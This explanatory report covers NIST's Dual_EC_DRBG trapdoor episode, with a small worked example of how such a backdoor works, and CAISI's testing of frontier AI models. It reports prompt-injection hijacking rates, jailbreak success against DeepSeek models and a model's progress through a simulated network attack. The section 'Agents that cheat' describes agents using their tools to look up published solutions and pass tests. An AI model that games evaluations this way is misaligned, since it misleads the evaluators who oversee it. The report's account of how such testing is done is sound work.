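Computers make secret keys from streams of numbers that should be unpredictable. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, and then even strong encryption gives no protection.

The generator in the second dispute, Dual_EC_DRBG, stores a secret number, called its state, and uses two published constants, P and Q. At each step it combines the state with Q to produce an output and with P to produce the next state. P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object widely used in cryptography, but the following example uses ordinary numbers to show the principle. In it, "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

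Suppose P is 17, Q is 5 and the secret state is 3.

output = 5³ mod 23 = 10

next state = 17³ mod 23 = 14

An outsider sees the 10 and should not be able to work out the 14. But suppose the person who supplied the constants started with Q and calculated P from it:

P = 5⁷ mod 23 = 17

That person knows the hidden number 7 and can apply it to the output:

10⁷ mod 23 = 14

This is the next state, which gives the next output, 5¹⁴ mod 23 = 13, and every output after that. The method works because raising 5 to the power 3 and then 7 gives the same result as raising it to the power 7 and then 3.

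Anyone can find the 7 by trial and error because the numbers in this example are small, but no known method can find the hidden number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time when the numbers are as large as those used in practice. If someone picks P and Q at random, a hidden number still exists, but nobody knows it. The constants look the same whether or not someone knows the hidden number, so nobody can tell by inspecting them whether there is a secret way in, which cryptographers call a trapdoor.

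The real generator removes 16 bits from each output before releasing it. Someone who knows the hidden number therefore has to try about 65,000 possibilities and check which one fits later outputs, which a computer can do quickly. Removing many more bits would have made the trapdoor impractical.

### How NIST adopted the generator

The NSA contributed the design to X9, a standards committee for the American financial industry, where NIST staff were editing a standard on random numbers. NIST then based its own standard on X9's. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes reports by outside experts that trace the warnings:

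- **October 2004.** NIST staff asked where the constants had come from. A contractor replied that the NSA had said not to talk about it.
- **2005.** Members of X9, including NIST, knew that whoever chose the constants could have a trapdoor. A patent application by Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone described such an "escrow key" and a way of choosing constants to avoid one.
- **2006.** Researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, like the throws of a weighted die. Removing more bits would have fixed this, and would also have disabled any trapdoor. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard without it.
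- **August 2007.** Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the possible trapdoor at a major cryptography conference. NIST replied to a critical magazine column that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and no plans to withdraw the generator.

NIST allowed manufacturers to generate their own constants by a method that others could check. But the standard advised against it, and a product had to include the NSA's constants to pass NIST's validation programme. NIST knew of no one who had asked to validate different ones. The NSA argued that its constants should stay because existing equipment used them. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the review panel, called this argument very weak, because two devices can communicate even if they generate their random numbers differently.

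In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it dropped the generator from its revised standard in 2015. More than 50 validated products had included it, and some versions of a widely sold software library from the company RSA had used it by default. Perhaps few people relied on it otherwise, so the episode probably harmed NIST's reputation more than it harmed users.

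### What the review panel found

NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the successor to the committee that had defended Astin, to examine what had gone wrong. The committee appointed seven outside experts, who reported individually. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and Ron Rivest of MIT thought it almost certain. But Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage by either agency.

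The experts agreed more closely about NIST's own failure. NIST had no elliptic-curve expert on its staff when it wrote the standard. Its few cryptographers concentrated on the other generators in the document, which they understood, and deferred to the NSA on this one. They discussed objections informally and kept incomplete records of how they resolved them. In Felten's account, one NIST employee admitted that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor when they should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one. Answering the second question required only mathematics that had been public for years, with no need to guess the NSA's intentions.

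Formal arrangements may have encouraged this deference. The law required NIST to consult the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement still in force when NIST published the standard, a joint working group reviewed NIST's proposals before the public saw them. If the agencies disagreed for more than 60 days, either could refer the matter to the defence and commerce secretaries, and NIST could not proceed in the meantime. Felten thought any NSA veto would have been inappropriate and possibly unlawful. A new agreement in 2010 dropped the provision.

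The panel could not establish whether the NSA had put pressure on NIST's managers. The NSA sent nobody to the main meeting and was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST for release. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent but that the evidence could not show whether it had also been complicit.

Excluding the NSA altogether would have deprived NIST of advice that has sometimes improved American standards. In the 1970s the NSA changed part of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in a way that looked suspicious. Academics later discovered a new method of attack and realised that the change had protected DES against it. But the NSA also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break. NIST needed enough expertise of its own to tell the good advice from the bad, and Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers instead of the handful it had.

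### Open competitions

The visiting committee also urged NIST to choose standards through open competitions where appropriate. NIST had already done this successfully twice. In 1997 it invited designs from around the world to replace DES. Fifteen teams qualified, and in 2000 NIST chose an entry by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A second competition, for a "hash function" that computes a short fingerprint of a file, ended in 2012 with another European winner. Several of the experts cited these competitions as the model for NIST's other work.

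In a competition, each team publishes its design and explains its choices, including any constants. Rival teams have the skill and motive to find faults. NIST doesn't need to match the NSA's expertise on every design, because cryptographers around the world publish attacks that anyone can check. Competitions also make it harder to change a standard quietly. In 2013 NIST proposed altering the winning hash function to make it faster. Cryptographers objected that this would reduce its security margin, and NIST dropped the idea.

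The hardest test has been the search for "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break most of the methods that now protect keys and digital signatures on the internet. NIST called for proposals in December 2016 and accepted 69 into the first round. In 2022, after several years of public scrutiny, one researcher showed how to break Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year, two others broke SIKE, another candidate that had survived several rounds, in about an hour on a single processor core.

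Some candidates in such a competition can be expected to be unsound, and the competition exposed both failures before NIST had standardised either method. In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards. In March 2025 it chose HQC as a backup based on different mathematics, and planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027. Rivest had recommended such backups in 2014, because any cryptographic method may suddenly fail.

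The competition took nearly eight years to produce its first standards and relied on a great deal of work that NIST did not pay for. Preneel had already warned that researchers lacked the time to check everything NIST published. NIST still makes the final choice and consults the NSA. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had helped design several entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of those contacts. A competition cannot rule out that the NSA knows of an attack nobody else has found, but it does prevent the NSA from supplying unexplained constants and asking everyone to trust them.

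### Different pressures and different protections

Weeks publicly pressured the bureau after it had published its result, so scientists could see what he had done and respond within days. The NSA influenced the standard while NIST was still drafting it, through colleagues whom NIST's staff trusted. Outsiders found the weakness, but for years their warnings changed little. There was no dismissal to protest, and NIST could keep saying that it had no proof of a trapdoor.

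A fixed term of office would have helped Astin, and it might have helped the heads of statistics offices whom governments have removed since. It would not have stopped NIST from adopting Dual_EC_DRBG, because nobody needed to threaten its director to get that decision. A single expert on elliptic curves, however, might have changed NIST's mind in 2006. In the battery dispute, the bureau's long experience with batteries enabled it to stand by its result but did not protect Astin from dismissal.

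Ellen Richey of the payments company Visa, another member of the review panel, recommended treating the NSA's two roles as an ordinary conflict of interest. The agency helps protect American communications but also benefits when it can break other people's. She suggested that NIST record what participants with such conflicts contribute, have someone else check it, and possibly exclude them from the final decision on their own proposals. These rules would be equally useful wherever a public body depends on a better-informed partner, including when security agencies help test frontier AI models.

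The two cases also differed in what outsiders could check. The Academy could judge the bureau's work on AD-X2 because the bureau had kept untreated cells for comparison and recorded the results, but nobody outside the NSA could check how it had chosen the constants P and Q. Felten pointed out that NIST could easily have removed the suspicion by generating new ones in a public ceremony, whether or not the NSA had done anything wrong.

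## CAISI: frontier model testing inside NIST

In November 2023 the Biden administration announced that NIST would house a new US AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. NIST had run blind tests of AI systems since the 1980s, and developers were used to handing it their software. It also had no power to fine a company or ban a product, so developers had less to fear from showing an unfinished model to NIST than to a regulator. But the institute would depend on the companies' goodwill for access and on the Commerce Department for almost everything else.

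In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to study "adversary" AI systems, including possible backdoors, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Defending American developers abroad gives CAISI a reason to be lenient when it tests their models.

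CAISI's official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The change probably follows from the September order on terminology, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

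### How CAISI arranges a test

The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies promised it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it published the results of pre-release tests it ran jointly with its British counterpart. CAISI has since made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and all of the agreements are voluntary.

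For a closed model, CAISI sends its questions to the developer's model through a cloud service and never holds the weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, CAISI tested the abilities of the American comparison models using versions without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests, since a blocked request reveals nothing about ability. It tested the safeguards using the versions available to the public. Only the developer can supply an unfiltered version, so the voluntary agreements matter most for the ability tests. The unfiltered models still had their training to refuse, so these tests may understate what a model could do for someone who had removed that training.

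CAISI downloads an open model's weights and runs them on rented cloud computers. It uses the developer's recommended settings, then tries to reproduce one or two of the developer's published scores to check that it has set the model up properly. Setup can affect scores. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 5–10% higher on the mathematics tests with a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai.

Tests of agents also need a spending limit, because a model that can keep trying will solve more tasks. CAISI sets the limit in "weighted tokens", tokens being the fragments of words that models read and write:

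weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, but rereads its notes so often that its total input reaches 10 million. Its count is 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000, just over the 500,000 that CAISI allows on a software repair test. Using the same limit for every model makes the comparison fair, but each score describes a model only at that limit, and a determined attacker could use far more tokens.

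NIST lacks the knowledge to judge some of a model's answers on its own. An evaluator who asks a model about nuclear weapons has to know whether the answer is right, and the right answer may be secret. In November 2024 the institute set up an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. The institute chaired the group, and the other agencies provided subject knowledge and access to classified material. This division of labour is sensible, but it again makes NIST dependent on better-informed partners, an arrangement that went wrong with the random-number standard.

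### The first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known publications concern models that anybody can download. On 30 September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). There were 19 benchmarks, some of them private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

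- **Capability.** The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on the 13 performance benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** Someone can hide instructions in, say, an email that an agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey such instructions.
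- **Jailbreaking.** With a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models.
- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statements left CAISI open to the accusation that it had chosen its comparisons to serve policy.

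Some of the choices came from politicians. Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, with no matching series on the weaknesses of American ones. The propaganda test covered only one government's narratives. The summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, so readers can't tell whether the rates were 6% and 0.5% or 60% and 5%. It also has no separate security figures for gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with downloadable weights, which makes it the closest equivalent to DeepSeek's models.

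CAISI's treatment of safeguards raises a similar problem. In its later tests of GLM-5.2, it compared American models with their outer filters against Chinese models without any, because a company that runs a downloaded model itself gets no filters. That is the right comparison for a buyer choosing between the products as they come, but it is less useful for judging whether the Chinese model itself is worse, since the buyer could add filters.

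None of this makes the measurements wrong. A generous choice of comparison model can't explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%, and Lutnick's conclusions were his own. But the press release put his interpretation above the findings, and few readers would tell the two apart.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May. The tone was drier. The results, in per cent of tasks solved, were as follows:

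| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
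| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| **Overall score** | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculates the overall score using item response theory, with the same basic formula as the simple model in NIST's statistical guidance. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6, which scores 199 points above V4, should solve it about 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which scores 460 points above V4, about 93% of the time.

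To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 matched. This was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI also plotted 35 models' scores on 16 benchmarks against the models' release dates, drew a straight line through each country's successive record-holders, and found the American line about eight months ahead.

The evaluation gives no margin of error for the lag, but one can estimate the part due to chance. GPT-5 scored about the same as V4, and Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, scored about 200 points more. That is about 33 points a month, so V4's 28-point margin corresponds to slightly less than a month.

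The choice of benchmarks matters much more. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In the table, V4 is within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the six benchmarks from SWE-Bench Verified downwards, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the first three. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so the first three benchmarks would carry half the weight if only these nine counted.

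CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, which is a strong reply to the suspicion that it went looking for bad results. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so developers have had little chance to train on them. A developer's good scores on public tests may partly reflect training on those tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public. V4 may be weaker at long tasks with software tools than at exam questions.

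If so, a single score describes it poorly. If all the questions on GPQA-Diamond were equally hard, a model 199 points behind Opus 4.6, which got 91% of them right, should get about 76%. V4 got 90%. A mixture of very easy and very hard questions would bring the expected scores closer together, but the results still suggest that V4 is about two months behind in science and further behind in hacking. The eight-month figure is an average over fields that CAISI weighted by judgement.

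To compare costs, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The filter is debatable, because a company might prefer a more expensive model that fails less often. But the result favoured DeepSeek and reversed the headline finding of September 2025, which an agency determined to make American products look good would have avoided.

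CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. The lag therefore appears to have fallen from eight months to six. However, the new comparison used 15 benchmarks and left out the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 had done badly, so part of the apparent fall could come from the change of tests. A statistics office that changed the contents of a price index would publish the old and new versions side by side for a while, and CAISI could do the same.

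### Agents that cheat

An agent may also get the right result in the wrong way. For example, an agent asked to find a flaw in a piece of software may use its internet access to look up a published solution. The scoring program would record a success, even though the agent has shown only that it can search the web.

CAISI and other evaluators have found that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests, according to NIST. CAISI built a program to search its past test transcripts for cheating and published what it learned in December 2025. Cheating is a problem of construct validity, so someone has to read what the agent did. It also strengthens the case for public testers who run the models themselves, because a developer's published score comes without the transcripts and outsiders can't check how the model got it.

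### The struggle for control in 2026

Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Unlike the head of the old National Bureau of Standards in 1953, Burns did not get his job back. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, again without explanation.

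Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, were to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. A model above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If the developer takes part in the voluntary scheme, the government then asks for access to the model up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

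The NSA's director helps set the threshold and also decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. CAISI continued to test models, and it kept its work on biology and chemistry because the order covers only cyber capabilities. But it lost the leading role in cyber, the field where frontier models had most alarmed the government.

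Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

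CAISI also had little say in that month's largest decision, the Commerce Department's use of export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer attributes the decision to a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI keep working and, "to the extent possible", publishing. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones. Budd's argument is good, but Chinese readers might doubt the reports because one of CAISI's defenders in Congress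 values them partly for steering customers away from Chinese products.

### How complete was the halt?

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), more than five weeks after the reported order. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at its release. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Its safeguards had gaps, though. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step.

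Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers let Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into. Still, the report appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, giving defenders useful warning that anyone would soon be able to run such a model.

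NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It lists a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. Both the guide and the draft use the term "super intelligence", so they presumably date from after the September order on terminology.

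This casts some doubt on the Associated Press report of 8 November, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". The pause may have been short, or it may have applied only to some reports. The second explanation fits what was published. Every model assessment that NIST lists after June is of a Chinese model, and American models appear only as comparisons, usually with better results. Members of Congress were still asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. If the administration allows CAISI to publish on foreign models but not on American ones, the series as a whole may be misleading even if each report is accurate.

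### Reporting to the White House

In October Reuters cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help run CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press then reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

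There is a case for this change. CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision in June because the people making it worked elsewhere. Officials who work beside the president's advisers can explain a result before a decision is made. According to the Associated Press, supporters also argue that the change could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

Secrecy also has benefits. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a certain kind of network would help criminals choose their tools. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, and some questions in biology or nuclear physics are dangerous in themselves. A developer may also show a public body more if it knows that its rivals won't see the results. The NSA also has hacking expertise that would take NIST many years to build.

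But most of these arguments apply to the tasks and transcripts, and do not justify withholding the overall results. CAISI reports PortBench scores with margins of error, although it has never published the questions. The Kimi K3 assessment states how far the model got through the network but does not give instructions for an attack. The government could likewise publish scores, methods and uncertainties, perhaps after a delay while companies repaired any weaknesses, and keep the classified questions secret.

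The risks of CAISI's closeness to the White House are harder to reduce. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has produced evidence of an altered result, but an informal arrangement may leave no written instruction to find, and a director who has seen a predecessor leave after four days could feel pressure without one. Advising the president and publishing measurements are both legitimate jobs, but combining them becomes a problem when the same few people do both and their superiors decide which measurements the public sees.

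### Money, staff and access

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, the figure in the Associated Press report. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government computing. Adding half the loan gives the $15 million that Transformer reports for 2026. Britain's AISI has a budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year, whether calculated from the comparison that gives CAISI one-eighth of the British budget, using $10 million, or the one that gives AISI "almost six times" the American budget, using $15 million. Because the loan is temporary, CAISI can't safely use it to hire permanent staff.

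AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. CAISI's staff are well regarded, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But people with such skills can earn far more at the companies whose models they test, and several have left. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (2025) recommends faster hiring, higher federal pay scales and retention bonuses for a larger "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

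Much of the set-up cost would go on secure computing. Some tests require the model's weights, for example because the evaluators want to examine its internal workings or use secret questions that must not reach the developer's servers. CAISI would then have to store files that foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The proposal calls for a facility that is cut off from the internet and built to withstand attacks by states. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with 16,000 for training the open model Llama 3.1 405B. The chips would be a modest expense next to the building and its security, which would take years to complete. Without such a facility, CAISI will have to keep testing the strongest models on their developers' terms.

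CAISI can't demand access, and no company or agency has to act on its findings. In reports on their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and mention none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because it may have reported its findings in confidence, but it leaves outsiders little basis for judging its work on American models. CAISI has some indirect influence through an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy. Losing a government contract matters to a developer, though probably less than delaying the launch of its main product.

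### Proposals for CAISI's future

The most modest plan is to write CAISI into law. At present a commerce secretary can rename it or change its duties with a press release. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would give it a legal basis and authorise up to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that he expected CAISI to do much the same work under the act, "maybe a little bit better". Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not by itself stop the White House from dismissing a director or withholding a report.

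Moving CAISI out of NIST would address a different worry, that the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with reporting that a successful American product is dangerous. The same bill calls for a study of such a move, and some members of Congress have considered the departments of Energy, War and State as new homes for it. The Department of Energy has secure laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets, and its supercomputers would let it solve the computing problem faster than NIST could. But CAISI would lose its daily contact with NIST's statisticians, and companies might be warier of a department that works on weapons. Any of these departments would also answer to the same president as Commerce does.

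The Great American AI Act, a larger draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and give CAISI a separate place within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Each developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Private firms can pay market salaries, which avoids the government's difficulty in hiring. But they depend on their clients, and a developer that can choose its auditor is likely to avoid a strict one.

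The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and decide which auditor examined which company. Auditors would then have no reason to please a client in the hope of repeat business. The proposal also responds to recent Supreme Court decisions, which the paper argues leave federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. If that is right, Congress can no longer protect a public tester simply by declaring it independent, and the case for keeping the measurements outside the government is stronger. However, the clearinghouse itself would still be under government oversight, and because joining would be voluntary, it may miss the developers that most need an audit.

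The federation's proposal on the executive order would bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for classified tests. These non-profit organisations work for the government under long contracts that restrict other work, so they don't need AI companies' money. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They could check the NSA's standards and measurements while the agencies kept the final decision. This seems the quickest way to get a second opinion on secret results, but it offers less protection from political pressure, because the defence department sponsors the centres and would choose which of them did the checking.

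Members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals by 4 December 2026, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, ending the reliance on goodwill. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, with better access than CAISI has had under any arrangement.

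The measurements would also matter more if a regulator could use them to block a model. A developer can ignore an unwelcome score in a voluntary report, but it would go to court over one that kept its product off the market. The regulator would then have to defend its choice of benchmarks, its weights and its margin of error, and explain why an agent's success was not cheating. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. CAISI's scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 imply a gain of 33 points a month. At that rate, the best models would gain about 600 points in those 18 months, which would multiply their odds of solving a given task by roughly 30, and many of today's tests would no longer distinguish between them.

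## The British and French metrology institutes beside the frontier testers

The United States placed its frontier testers inside its metrology institute. Britain and France had metrology institutes just as old, but neither did the same. Britain set up AISI in November 2023 as a new unit within a government department, and left its metrology institute, NPL, to work on measuring AI more generally. France grouped its metrology institute, the LNE, with public research and security bodies under a shared name, INESIA, without founding a new agency.

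### What NPL offers and what it declines

In its position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NPL says it wants to bring to AI what it does for physical measurement: stating the uncertainty of a result, tracing data back to their source, and supplying standard datasets that developers can test against. It plans to start with medicine and manufacturing, and eventually to offer on-demand checks of specific aspects of AI systems.

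According to the paper, metrologists' thoroughness makes it hard for them to work quickly, and their institutes have far less money and fewer staff than the large technology companies. It would therefore be "unwise to compete with Big Tech" or to run and maintain large AI systems. Continuing conformity assessment of AI is probably also outside the institutes' remit, and the paper leaves it to regulators or specialised organisations that know the field. Most institutes also lack staff who study how AI affects organisations and society, so they need partners for that work.

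These limits would rule out much of what AISI does, because a frontier tester has to keep up with new models every few months, run agents for hours and judge whether an answer would help an attacker. But the limits are partly due to funding. CAISI, which is part of NIST, recruited frontier specialists, so a metrology institute can acquire such skills if its government pays for them.

The British government has paid NPL for something smaller, a Centre for AI Measurement announced in January 2026. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax over the four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year, according to the notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy. If a researcher costs £130,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 20 researchers and leave nothing for computing.

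The contract requires NPL to set up the centre, research good ways of evaluating AI, help companies develop and check products for AI assurance (evidence that a system is fit for its intended use), and share knowledge across the field. The research is to focus on "highly capable AI systems". This is ambitious, because NPL had just ruled out competing with the companies that build them. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, citing technical reasons and a lack of reasonable alternatives.

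*NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that the centre is the main part of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* puts the whole fund at £11 million, which would leave little for anything besides the centre. NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, told ITPro that he wanted the centre to become "an independent national resource" that also supports economic growth and national security.

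In its first months the centre mostly consulted and planned. In September 2026 it asked for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, with a deadline of 9 October. Crick (2026) publicised the call in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* and pointed out that users need to know how far a test result applies in their own setting. The centre officially launched on 10 November. The programme in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists talks by NPL scientists on turning general frameworks into measurement "protocols", and panels that included people from the Alan Turing Institute, industry and AISI. NPL already runs the AI Standards Hub with the Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution.

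### Testing a program that reads brain scans

Such a protocol might build on an NPL report, *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which gives developers a sequence of checks. One of its examples is a program that classifies MRI brain scans as healthy, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease.

The tester checks that every file has the right format and every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) has a value in the expected range. Large values can dominate the training, so the developer may rescale all values to a common range. Missing values must be filled in or dropped. Adel and colleagues warn that inconsistent data can do more damage than an outright error, because the program still produces an answer and nobody notices the fault.

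It helps to check the mix of patients, because people rarely have a brain scan without a reason and healthy scans may be scarce. If only 100 of 1,000 scans are healthy, a program that calls everybody ill is right 90% of the time. Developers can balance the data by repeating scans from the rare class or leaving out some from the common one.

Deleting a sensitive attribute such as race does not remove its influence, because a model can often infer it from other information, such as an address. To check for bias, the tester has to compare the program's decisions across groups.

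Testers should check both a model's training and its results. A large model trained on little data may memorise its training scans and fail on new ones, while a model that is too simple misses real patterns. The tester therefore needs scans the model has not seen.

Evaluators should check what the particular use requires. A clinical program, for example, may have to explain its answers and cope with new data. Explanations are hard to score because clinicians may disagree about whether an explanation is sound.

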